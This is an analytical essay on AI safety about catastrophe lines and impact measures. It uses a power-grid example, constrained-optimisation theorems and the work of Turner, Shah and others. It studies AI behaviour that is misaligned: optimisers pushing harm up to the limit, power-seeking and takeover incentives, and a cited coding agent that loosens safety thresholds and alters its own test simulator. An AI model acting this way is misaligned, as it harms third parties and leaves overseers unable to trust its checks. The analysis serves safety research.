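# Does Harm Just Under a Catastrophe Line Matter?

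## What a catastrophe line is and why an optimiser settles beside it

A catastrophe line is a limit on how much harm an AI system's plans may do. Designers forbid every plan above the line and let the system choose among those below it. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage a system does to things in its way that its objective leaves out. Designers don't have to specify everything people care about, as long as they can rule out the worst outcomes, but the line still permits a good deal of lesser damage. How worrying that is depends on how close the chosen plans come to the line, and a system that searches hard for the best permitted plan tends to choose one right beside it.

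### Side effects and impact measures

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody will think of everything. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), pointed out that the robot could have gone around the vase, so breaking it was unnecessary for the objective. She thinks the same is true of many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI, such as a machine with the goal of making paperclips that wrecks everything else along the way.

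Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers could score how much a plan changes the world, rather than list every object, such as a vase, that the agent shouldn't break. They could then penalise the agent according to the score or give it a limited "budget" of impact. The formula that produces the score is called an impact measure. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the task of building one into choosing a baseline world to compare against, measuring distance from that baseline, and modelling what the plan will do. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent can lower its score by undoing changes that people make. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) used the world in which the AI was never switched on.

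Naiff and Goel review two main families of distance measure. Relative reachability measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages these losses. Attainable utility adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of assorted goals, compared with doing nothing. An agent that seizes a lot of power changes its ability to achieve nearly all of them.

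Both measures are value-agnostic, meaning that their definitions use no information about what people value (at least if nobody picks the goals with human values in mind). The hope is that "low impact" will prove easier to specify than the full range of human values. However, Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that a measure based on the movement of large objects would rate a slight drift in the planets' orbits, a billion years from now, as a far larger impact than the killing of every human.

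A catastrophe line requires a measure that gives catastrophes high scores and useful plans low scores, with a wide enough gap to place the line between them. The measure does not have to score minor harms, such as a broken vase, accurately.

### A running example

Suppose an AI manages a region's electricity supply with the goal of cutting costs, and its impact score is the damage to third parties in millions of dollars. (A dollar figure is not value-agnostic, since somebody had to put a price on the damage, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Harm becomes catastrophic at 1,000, which is the true catastrophe point regardless of where anyone draws the line. The designers draw the catastrophe line at 100. The margin is the distance between the two, here tenfold. Damage of 95 or 99 is near-line harm, which is allowed because it falls just under the line.

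A single number for the true catastrophe point is a simplification. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat catastrophe as a matter of degree. They start from the value people could expect if nobody deployed the agent, $V^{\emptyset}$, and compare it with the value of a course of events that has no relation to human preferences, $V^{\perp}$, roughly a world without the benefits of past and future human effort. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, when

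$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below $V^{\emptyset}$. On this account, there is no catastrophe point until somebody picks an $\eta$, and the 1,000 in the example stands for such a choice.

The AI has five plans to choose from. For now, treat the figures as certain.

| Plan | Saving ($ million) | Damage to third parties ($ million) |
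|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shift demand to off-peak hours | 40 | 2 |
| Trim maintenance | 60 | 30 |
| Trim maintenance and backup | 65 | 98 |
| Drop all reserves | 200 | 1,500 |

### Two decision rules

Write $u(p)$ for the usefulness of a plan $p$ and $I(p)$ for its impact. The line rule is

$$\max_p\; u(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(p) \le R,$$

and the penalty rule is

$$\max_p\; u(p) - \frac{I(p)}{R}.$$

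In the line rule, $R$ is the line itself, while in the penalty rule it is how many dollars of extra damage the system may do for each extra dollar it saves. Raising $R$ makes the system take more risks under both rules.

With the line at 100 million, the line rule selects the plan that trims both maintenance and backup. That plan saves 5 million more than trimming maintenance alone but does 68 million more damage to outsiders. The extra damage doesn't affect the choice because both totals, 30 million and 98 million, are under the line.

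Under the penalty rule every unit of damage counts against the plan. At $R = 1$ the best choice is to shift demand, which scores 38. At $R = 5$ it is to trim maintenance, which scores 54. The plan with damage of 98 does not win at any exchange rate. It overtakes plain trimming only once $R$ passes 13.6 (the extra 68 of damage divided by the extra 5 of saving), and dropping all reserves already scores highest once $R$ passes 10.5. So the penalty rule avoids the plan beside the line, but it still chooses the catastrophe if the designer sets the exchange rate too high. At $R = 100$, a figure that looked cautious as a line, the system drops all reserves.

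Armstrong and Levinstein guarded against this by putting an upper bound on usefulness, so that no gain could outweigh an unlimited penalty. Their early version of the penalty multiplies impact by a scaling factor instead of dividing it by $R$. Simple penalties are in use on current systems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) covers language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that is not present. It reports that penalising those favours cut the rate of harm in trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

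### Why the selected plan lands at the line

A real grid offers far more than five plans. Wherever a little more damage lowers the cost a little further, each plan below the line has a neighbour that is slightly cheaper, slightly worse for outsiders and still allowed. An optimiser under the line rule keeps moving to the cheaper neighbour until any further step would cross the line. The plan it returns, the selected plan, is therefore not a random draw from the plans below the line.

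Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state a precise version. Their setting is the constrained Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, collecting reward and running up cost as it goes. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent must maximise expected total reward $J_r$ while keeping expected total cost $J_c$ at or below a limit $d$, with later steps counting for less. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, allows every stationary policy (one that does not change over time), and has two further conditions:

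- at least one policy meets the limit;
- no policy that would be best without the limit meets it.

Every best permitted policy then has $J_c = d$ exactly. It uses the whole budget.

The proof works by mixing. Suppose some best permitted policy $\pi^*$ cost less than $d$. Take a policy $\pi_r$ that is best when there is no limit. It must earn strictly more than $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would itself be an unconstrained best policy that meets the limit, which the second condition rules out. Now blend the two, giving weight $\lambda$ to $\pi_r$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the share of time an agent spends on each state and action, so the blend earns more than $\pi^*$ for any $\lambda$ above zero, and it stays within the limit as long as

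$$\lambda \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive, so a better permitted policy exists, and $\pi^*$ was not the best after all.

In the grid example, if the limit of 100 applies to average damage, an optimiser could drop all reserves with probability 1/21 and otherwise trim maintenance, which has damage of 30. Average damage would then be exactly 100 and the average saving about 66.7, more than the 65 saved by the plan with damage of 98.

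The limit is now an active constraint, meaning that the chosen plan meets it exactly and relaxing it would change the choice. There is a price attached. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, engineers often solve such problems by rewriting the limit as a penalty,

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

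where $J$ is the reward, $J_C$ the cost, and $\lambda$ is now a charge per unit of cost that tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall while it has room to spare. In the grid example the charge settles at about 0.095, so raising the line by $1 million would buy roughly $95,000 of extra savings. This is also the exchange rate of 10.5 turned upside down, the rate at which the penalty rule is indifferent between trimming maintenance and dropping all reserves. A line on average damage thus behaves like a penalty whose rate adjusts until the budget is gone.

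The theorem describes the best policy, and real training often stops short of it. Fan and colleagues compared three training methods on one simulated navigation task. Their own method, which deliberately pushes the policy towards the limit, earned the highest reward with costs close to the limit, while the other two settled well inside it. One task is weak evidence about training in general. Still, Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a shortcoming, and they prove that where small changes that raise cost also raise reward, an agent can use part of that budget to earn more reward without breaking the limit. Better optimisation should therefore close the gap.

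An optimiser does not always settle beside the line. If shifting demand to off-peak hours were the cheapest way to run the grid, the system would choose it with or without a line, and damage would stay at 2. The theorem's second condition excludes this case. There may also be a gap between the available plans and the line. Without the plan with damage of 98, the system would choose plain trimming, with damage of 30, because no other plan lies between 30 and the line. Such a gap does not keep the system away from a limit on average damage, because mixing plans can produce averages within the gap.

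### What the line limits

The example so far has used a line on damage and a line on average damage interchangeably, but the difference greatly affects what a line can guarantee. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety limit. For present purposes, these can be grouped into limits on actual harm, forecast harm and the probability of harm.

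A line on actual harm requires total damage to stay at or under 100 however events turn out, or "with probability 1" in Wachi and colleagues' notation. The gamble from the mixing argument fails this test because it causes damage of 1,500 one time in 21. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the general point that mixing a safe action with a violating one can be advantageous when the limit applies to the average, but not when it must hold on every path. Under a line on actual harm, the AI goes back to trimming maintenance and backup, with damage of 98.

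A line on forecast harm usually limits the expected total, as in Fan and colleagues' theorem. The gamble passes.

A line on probability might cap the chance of damage above 100 at 1%. The AI's best option is then to drop all reserves with probability 1% and to trim maintenance and backup otherwise, which again takes it right up to the limit. Average damage is about 112, so a limit of 100 on average damage would forbid this choice. The one-in-21 gamble satisfies the average limit but breaks the 1% limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, although a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on probability.

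Defenders of catastrophe lines say that whatever passes is non-catastrophic by construction and, if the margin is wide, acceptable. For a line on actual harm, the first claim is true by definition, provided the line is at or below the true catastrophe point. If catastrophe begins at damage of 1,000, a line at 100 rules it out, but a line at 1,200 would let through damage of 1,100. For a line on forecast harm, the claim is not true by definition, even with the line at 100, because the forecast may be wrong, and a perfectly accurate average of 100 can still include a one-in-21 chance of 1,500. A line on probability guarantees only that the chance of exceeding a given level of harm stays under the stated figure.

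## The case for accepting harm under a conservative line

Alex Turner, the AI safety researcher who introduced the attainable utility measure, argued in detail that harm near the line is acceptable if the margin is wide. Turner wrote that with a safe impact measure, agents might still have bad goals but would do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has the same aim. Nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, so Turner investigated whether people could at least build smart agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own initiative.

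### The argument step by step

Turner did not set the reply out as a formal argument, but it can go like this:

1. Nobody can yet write an objective that captures everything people value, so capable AI systems will sometimes pursue objectives that are partly wrong.
2. Designers can build an impact measure that gives every catastrophe a much higher score than the plans people need from the system.
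3. They can therefore draw a line that permits useful plans and still lies far below the nearest catastrophe.
4. People can recover from any harm that falls under such a line.
5. So near-line harm is an acceptable price for a useful system that cannot cause a catastrophe.

The point about recovery came up in an exchange between Turner and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah pointed out that people might have cared enormously about being better than machines at games, and then the Go-playing program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by shutting it off. On Turner's account, real catastrophes differ from more benign harms because they destroy people's ability to achieve their goals, so an impact measure has worked if people can recover from the bad things an agent does.

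If a catastrophe is a loss that people can't recover from, a line below the true catastrophe point permits only losses that they can recover from. Recovery may still be expensive. In the grid example, outsiders can recover from $98 million in damage, but they are that much worse off in the meantime. The argument is therefore more persuasive if designers can also keep the permitted harm small, and much of Turner's work on setting the limit helps them do that.

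### An impact budget measured in paperclips

Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip on request, using a tiny amount of energy. The impact of making that paperclip, $I_1$, serves as the unit, and designers give the agent a budget of $N$ units. The agent then chooses

$$\max_p\; u(p) - \frac{I(p)}{N I_1},$$

which is the penalty rule with $R = N I_1$. Usefulness runs from 0 to 1. A plan whose impact exceeds the budget pays a penalty of more than 1, so its total is negative and the agent would do better to do nothing. The budget is therefore a line with a charge on all the impact beneath it.

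The charge changes which plan the system chooses in the grid example. If the largest saving, $200 million, counts as a usefulness of 1, a budget of 1,000 amounts to an exchange rate of 5. At that rate, the system only trims maintenance. With a plain line at 1,000, it would still choose the plan with damage of 98.

An agent could try to get a bigger budget by raising the unit, making the paperclip more impactful. To prevent this, Turner proposed a penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can earn, on any action the agent expects to raise the unit. Shah thought this would rule out about half of all actions, a serious problem for an agent that works in many small steps. Turner called this a great point.

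Designers don't know in advance how many paperclips' worth of impact a useful plan requires. Turner's advice was to start with a very small limit $N$, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent is useful. An agent with bad goals is then allowed only a small impact in pursuing them. Each increase still carries some risk, because nobody knows which new plans it allows until somebody tries it. Turner also agreed with the researcher Abram Demski that greedy people could easily abuse the scheme, presumably by raising the limit again after a low one had worked. Turner saw no reliable way to find the lowest workable limit automatically without information about human values.

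In *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner reported some experimental support for raising the budget in steps, from tests in very simple simulated worlds. In one of them, the agent has to reach a goal without stopping a person from eating sushi. Such tests can show that the procedure works when the designers already know what every action does, but people worry about advanced AI in situations where the designers don't know this.

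Starting low also makes near-line harm less worrying. If designers stop at the first useful setting, the line sits just above the plans they wanted anyway. Suppose the grid's operators would be happy with savings of $60 million. They raise a plain line from zero until the savings reach that figure, at a line of 30. The selected plan is right beside the line, but it causes only about 3% as much damage as the smallest catastrophe.

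### How much room a tenfold gap gives

Raising the limit slowly is only safe if a satisfactory plan appears well before a catastrophe does. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, gives a way to measure the room between them under the penalty rule. As $R$ rises, different plans take their turn as the best one. Let $R_{\text{sat}}$ be a value by which a satisfactory plan must have become best, and let $R_{\text{cat}}$ be a value below which no catastrophe can be best. The set of plans is $\alpha$-buffered, for some $\alpha$ above zero, when

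$$\frac{R_{\text{cat}}}{R_{\text{sat}}} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, designers who have reached $R_{\text{sat}}$ could nearly double $R$ before there was any danger of a catastrophe winning.

It would be hopeless to work this out by listing every plan a capable AI might think of. Turner proved that a few estimates are enough. Let $I_{\text{cat}}$ be the smallest impact of any catastrophe and $I_{\text{sat}}$ the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that are worse than an alternative with no more impact. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in usefulness between the best and worst reasonable plans. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1, then $R_{\text{cat}} = I_{\text{cat}}$ and $R_{\text{sat}} = I_{\text{sat}}/\Delta$ are valid bounds, and the plans are $\alpha$-buffered whenever

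$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\,\Delta \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and reasonable plans span 0.3 of usefulness. Call the largest reasonable impact 1 unit. The two bounds then work as follows:

- A catastrophe earns at most 1 and pays a penalty of at least $10/R$. It can't beat doing nothing until $R$ reaches 10.
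- The best reasonable plan pays at most $1/R$. Once $R$ passes $1/0.3$, or about 3.33, it beats every plan that is at least 0.3 less useful, including the worst reasonable plan and everything below it.

When $R$ is between 3.33 and 10, the system is certain to select a plan that is good enough and not a catastrophe. The ratio of the bounds is 3, so $\alpha$ is 2. A team that starts at 1 and doubles $R$ each time can't skip this range. It will try 1, 2 and 4, and get a satisfactory plan at 4.

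Turner also gives a refined criterion, which compares the catastrophe with the worst reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. Suppose that plan has a usefulness of 0.4. A catastrophe has at least 9 units more impact and at most 0.6 more usefulness, so it can't win until $R$ reaches $9/0.6 = 15$. Dividing 15 by 3.33 gives 4.5. The post describes this result as "4.5-buffering", but 4.5 is the value of $1 + \alpha$, so $\alpha$ is 3.5. (One of the post's own exercises follows the definition correctly. With reasonable plans between 0.5 and 0.7 and a tenfold ratio, the same formula gives 3.6, and the exercise has $\alpha$ as 2.6.)

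The theorem also applies to the grid, with usefulness still measured in millions of dollars. Suppose reasonable plans save between 40 and 60 and do at most 30 in damage, catastrophes begin at 1,000, and no plan saves more than 200. A satisfactory plan must then have become best by $30/20 = 1.5$, and no catastrophic plan can be best before $1{,}000/200 = 5$. The complete table of plans shows that plain trimming is best from 1.4 to 10.5. The guaranteed range of 1.5 to 5 is therefore narrower than the true one, but designers can find it without seeing the table.

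The buffer is a ratio, so it doesn't determine where to start. Turner illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its plans are 1-buffered and intends to start at $R = 1$. Because the unit of impact hasn't been fixed, that might be well past the first catastrophe. Turner's solution is to start at the impact of making one paperclip and increase $R$ in steps of that size.

The calculation is simpler for a plain catastrophe line. Reasonable plans become available by the time the line reaches 1, and catastrophes only when it reaches 10, so this tenfold gap gives an $\alpha$ of at least 9. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, preferred a line because an AI might find a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a usefulness of $10^{1000}$, probably by taking over the universe, and no sensible penalty would outweigh that usefulness. Turner replied that usefulness is capped at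 1, the same kind of safeguard that Armstrong and Levinstein used, so the penalty is fine if the theorem's conditions hold.

### Why there might be a gap

The rest of the argument depends on the factor of 10, which is an assumption. Turner concedes that any estimate of the ratio will be informal, though it would at least address the right thing. He expects the ratio to be large because catastrophes require an agent to gain far more power than ordinary tasks do.

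In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) defines an objective catastrophe as an event that destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want, such as an asteroid strike. The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". It follows from the claims that people's long-run prospects stay reasonably good as long as they keep control of the future, and that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control away only if it wants more power for its own goal.

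If this is right, an agent that gains little power won't cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal is. Many useful tasks seem to need little power. For example, an AI that makes paperclips could slightly improve the production process without building lots of factories or copying itself. Turner suggested that if catastrophes require, say, ten times as much power as reasonable plans, designers could safely relax the penalty until a reasonable plan appears. Nobody has measured the actual ratio.

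Turner attached probabilities to these ideas at the end of the series of posts:

| Statement | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Penalising gains in power, as a concept, prevents catastrophe if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Some version of attainable utility preservation solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
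| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists | 25% |

Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and that the concept works as intended. Turner was much less confident that anyone could turn the concept into a simple formula, which a designer would need to draw a line. Turner also noted that the theorems on power-seeking cover only optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner later added a warning to the post on the conjecture, saying that it treats reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which Turner now considered a serious misconception. Reward changes how a system develops during training, but the system doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward. So even if the best policy for a flawed reward seeks power, the trained system might not.

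The wording of the conjecture is also weaker than the argument requires. Joe Collman, in a comment on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, compared it to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. That is true, but people with oxygen would still die there of something else. Likewise, even if power-seeking is the usual cause of catastrophes, an agent that doesn't seek power could still be unsafe. The argument needs the stronger claim that, unless the goal is to harm people, an optimal policy is catastrophic only because of power-seeking.

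Turner's post includes an exception to the conjecture, in which an AI mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The catastrophe in the running example is similar. Dropping all reserves does 1,500 of damage and gives the AI no extra power, so a measure that penalized only gains in power would allow it. The full attainable utility measure might do better because it also penalizes losses of ability, but only if the blackout affected what the AI could do. The conjecture is more plausible for an agent that might take over than for one that runs dangerous equipment.

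Charlie Steiner wrote that a powerful agent that must avoid objective catastrophes still has an incentive to dethrone humans, and so to do roughly the worst thing for them that isn't an objective catastrophe. Turner replied that "not an objective catastrophe" was only a useful concept, not what the agent would optimise for. The actual proposal penalises the agent for gaining power. This seems a fair answer to Steiner's case, since dethroning humanity would involve an enormous gain in power, but it relies on the penalty. An agent that only had to avoid objective catastrophes would still have the incentive Steiner described.

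### What remains if plans fill the range

If good enough plans exist at an impact of 1 and catastrophes begin at 10, the theorem gives the same bounds whether or not there are plans in between. But those plans do affect what a line permits. If designers estimate that a line at 7 is safe and set it there, an optimiser will find a plan with an impact close to 7, even though a plan with an impact of 1 would have satisfied them. If they start with a low line and stop raising it once they get a good enough plan, they avoid most of this extra harm.

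The case is much weaker when the impact of reasonable plans is closer to that of a catastrophe. Suppose the grid were in such poor condition that every plan worth having did damage of up to 500, with catastrophe still at 1,000. The ratio of catastrophic to reasonable impact would be only 2. With the same usefulness figures as in Turner's example, the loose criterion gives 0.6 and the refined one 0.5, and both need to exceed 1. There might still be a safe setting for the penalty, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. With those usefulness figures, even the refined criterion can guarantee a buffer only if catastrophes have more than three times the impact of reasonable plans.

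A plain line would still be useful here. Designers could set it at 600, which would allow the reasonable plans and rule out the catastrophes. But the selected plan might then do damage of nearly 600, and a catastrophe could pass if the measure scored it at 60% of its true damage. Defenders would still be right that harm under an accurately measured line is not catastrophic, but they could no longer say that it is small or that a rough estimate of where catastrophe begins is good enough.

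### What caution costs

A line low enough to be safe may also be too low for the system to do anything worthwhile. Shah argued that an impact measure can't be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still leave the AI enough freedom to be useful. He thought impact and value are different enough that a measure with no information about values will either miss some catastrophe or block a great deal of useful work. To show how easily designers could get the first two properties without the third, he described a measure under which the AI would be perfectly safe but never do anything, because every plan except inaction gets a penalty of 2 and usefulness can't exceed 1.

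A less artificial example was designing a robot to care for elderly people. Shah tentatively claimed that Turner's measure would either prevent an AI from designing the robot or permit some other plan that ends in catastrophe. One of his reasons was that a good enough design might teach people how to build a dangerous AI.

Turner answered that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, or a goal that an agent could not pursue in some low-impact way. The measure rules out certain methods but not the goal itself. Turner also distrusted claims about every possible measure, because it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it", and researchers had made this mistake about impact measures before. Turner added that the measure gives an agent a reason to avoid actions that would change its chance of being shut down. People tend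 to shut down systems that do things they dislike, so the agent would take some account of their wishes without anybody specifying them.

Shah replied that the more a measure relies on people's approval, the less independent of values it is. He admitted that he had no proof, and asked only that anyone who proposes a measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. That seems reasonable, because the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence when the plans come from a system that is better at finding plans than its critics are. But a defender of catastrophe lines doesn't need all three properties. The grid's designers gave up independence from values when they put a price on damage, in exchange for a better chance at the other two.

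Some of the loss is unavoidable. Turner accepted that a penalty on power restrains well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones. An AI that had to keep the whole future stable, for example by stopping other people's dangerous AIs, would need a great deal of power, and the penalty would probably prevent it from getting any. On smaller tasks the loss may be small. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The agent had to preserve its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal, and it completed its assigned task and avoided many side effects with what the researchers called modest overhead. The result is evidence against the idea that such agents end up doing nothing, though avoiding many side effects in a simulation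 falls short of ruling out every catastrophe.

Other designs give impact a smaller role. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines an extended version of Turner's measure with deference to people, preservation of their access to the off switch, and truthfulness. The agent's task is a fifth component with a capped reward, and large differences in weight keep it from overriding the other four. The impact measure therefore doesn't have to prevent every bad outcome by itself.

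*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains a theoretical result relevant to whether a restricted agent can be useful at all. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that optimises an imperfect version of what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator that tests its code, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

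They then restrict the agent. Let $P_0$ be a random choice among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's particular wishes. The restricted agent chooses its own mixture of policies, $P$, by

$$\max_P\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the imperfect objective, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ departs from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. The theorem, which they name Goldilocks' Law, covers objectives that carry as little information as one likes about the designer's wishes. For some such objective and some positive $\lambda$, the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The one condition is that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The intuition is that even a poor guide is better than picking at random, provided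 the agent follows it only a little.

The result supports the claim that an agent can be both limited and useful, but it doesn't show that a particular catastrophe line would make it so. It proves that a suitable objective and $\lambda$ exist but gives no method for finding them, and the improvement could be tiny. The restriction also applies to how far the agent departs from its starting behaviour, whereas a catastrophe line applies to harm. Developers already use similar restrictions when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce how much value a system can produce. They suggest that designers might avoid some of this loss by updating the objective while the system is running, based on what it does and what it asks them about outcomes it is unsure of.

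## The objection that the line may be in the wrong place

Designers have to estimate where catastrophe begins, because testing for that point would risk causing one. They also have to estimate how much harm a plan will do before the AI carries it out. A plan scored under the line could therefore still turn out to be a catastrophe, either because designers set the line too high (a placement error) or because the impact measure underestimated the plan's harm (a forecast error).

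In the grid example, the designers believe catastrophe begins at damage of 1,000. If the region's hospitals have unreliable backup generators, it might begin at 80. The plan with damage of 98 is then a catastrophe, even though the measure scored it correctly. Alternatively, 1,000 may be right, but the forecast of 98 leaves out the water pumps that fail along with the power, so the actual damage is 1,200.

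The margin has to cover errors in the harm forecast and in the estimate of where catastrophe begins, and these errors multiply. If catastrophe begins at 500 rather than 1,000, the designers' tenfold margin is only fivefold, so a plan right at the line is catastrophic if it does five times its forecast harm.

If the designers put the line in the wrong place, the error doesn't grow as the AI considers more plans. It still matters more with an optimiser, because the plan it selects tends to sit right at the line, wherever that is. Developers do revise such lines. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds concern what a model can do, not how much harm a plan would cause, but Anthropic also has to decide where the danger begins before anyone has seen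 the catastrophe.

### The optimiser's curse

Forecast errors get worse when someone uses the forecasts to choose a plan. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have an error in its favor.

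Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values of the options moved further apart. An AI with thousands of nearly identical plans just under the line should therefore expect more disappointment than one whose plans differ more in value.

The curse affects the AI in the grid example less directly, because the AI is looking for large savings rather than low harm forecasts. A plan that really does damage of 300 can pass a line at 100 only if the measure underestimates its damage. The permitted plans therefore include dangerous plans whose damage was underestimated and leave out some harmless plans whose damage was overestimated. Plans that cut more reserves also tend to save more money, because they remove more of the equipment that prevents damage. Suppose three versions of a plan all have forecast damage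 of 98 but really do 60, 98 and 300, and save $62 million, $65 million and $75 million respectively. The AI picks the third version because it saves the most, and it can do so without knowing that the forecast is wrong.

Safety precautions usually cost money, so there is probably some connection between savings and hidden damage. Without one, the AI's choice would be no worse than picking a permitted plan at random.

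A more accurate forecasting model may not solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines analysts who use predictive models both to choose a policy and to estimate how much it will help. The analysts may point out that their model is accurate on new data, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the type of model is flexible enough to include the truth, or that they used separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example that meets all four conditions and still produces arbitrarily large false gains. The usual techniques for preventing overfitting introduce a small bias. It hardly matters on the historical data, but the optimiser shifts decisions towards the cases where the bias is favourable.

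They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. The standard method still gave estimated gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published work. Researchers behind some of the published figures have since established real gains using a method without a predictive model. The error in the simulation overstates benefits, whereas a catastrophe line fails because harm is understated, but an optimiser can exploit either kind of error.

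### How often an estimated limit fails

Even an unbiased estimate is unreliable if the solution sits exactly on the limit. In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) considered a learner that must keep the average of some quantity at or below a limit but can only calculate that average over a sample. The learner returns the best solution whose sample average meets the limit. They proved that, as the sample grows, the probability that this solution's true average exceeds the limit approaches one half.

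When the limit is an active constraint, the solution's sample average is exactly at the limit. Its true average differs from that limit by the sampling error, which in a large sample is about as likely to be positive as negative. The theorem also requires technical conditions, such as smooth cost functions and a single best solution.

A margin solves this problem. Let $\bar C$ be a solution's average cost in the sample, $d$ the limit, $s$ the estimated standard deviation of the cost and $n$ the sample size. For 95% confidence, the learner can require

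$$\bar C \le d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Xue and colleagues achieve nearly the same thing in a form that is easier to compute. Suppose the grid's designers estimate average damage from 400 simulated months, and monthly damage has a standard deviation of 200. The standard error is 10, so a limit of about 84 on the simulated average would keep the true average under 100 about 95% of the time. A tenfold margin is far more than the designers need for this kind of sampling error.

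But these errors are mild, because the sample comes from the same conditions in which the system will operate, and collecting more data shrinks them. Neither is necessarily true of a forecast about a plan nobody has tried.

### Why testing random plans isn't enough

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that rely on a learned model. A decision $x$ is safe when the true constraint value $h(x)$ is at most 0, and the model's estimate of that value is $\hat h(x)$. For a catastrophe line, $h(x) = 0$ would be the true catastrophe point. Designers who don't fully trust the model can add a margin $\hat q$ and require $\hat h(x) + \hat q \le 0$.

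A standard way to choose the margin is conformal prediction. Designers draw decisions at random, measure how far the model underestimates each one, and make $\hat q$ large enough to cover, say, 90% of the errors. For a new decision $X$ drawn in the same way,

$$\Pr\big(h(X) \le \hat h(X) + \hat q\big) \ge 0.9.$$

This guarantee requires hardly any assumptions about the model, but it applies to random decisions. What matters for safety is the selected risk,

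$$R = \Pr_c\big(h(x^*(c)) > 0\big),$$

where $c$ is an objective drawn from those the system will face and $x^*(c)$ is the decision the optimiser returns for it. Thind and colleagues proved that good coverage of random decisions puts no limit at all on the selected risk.

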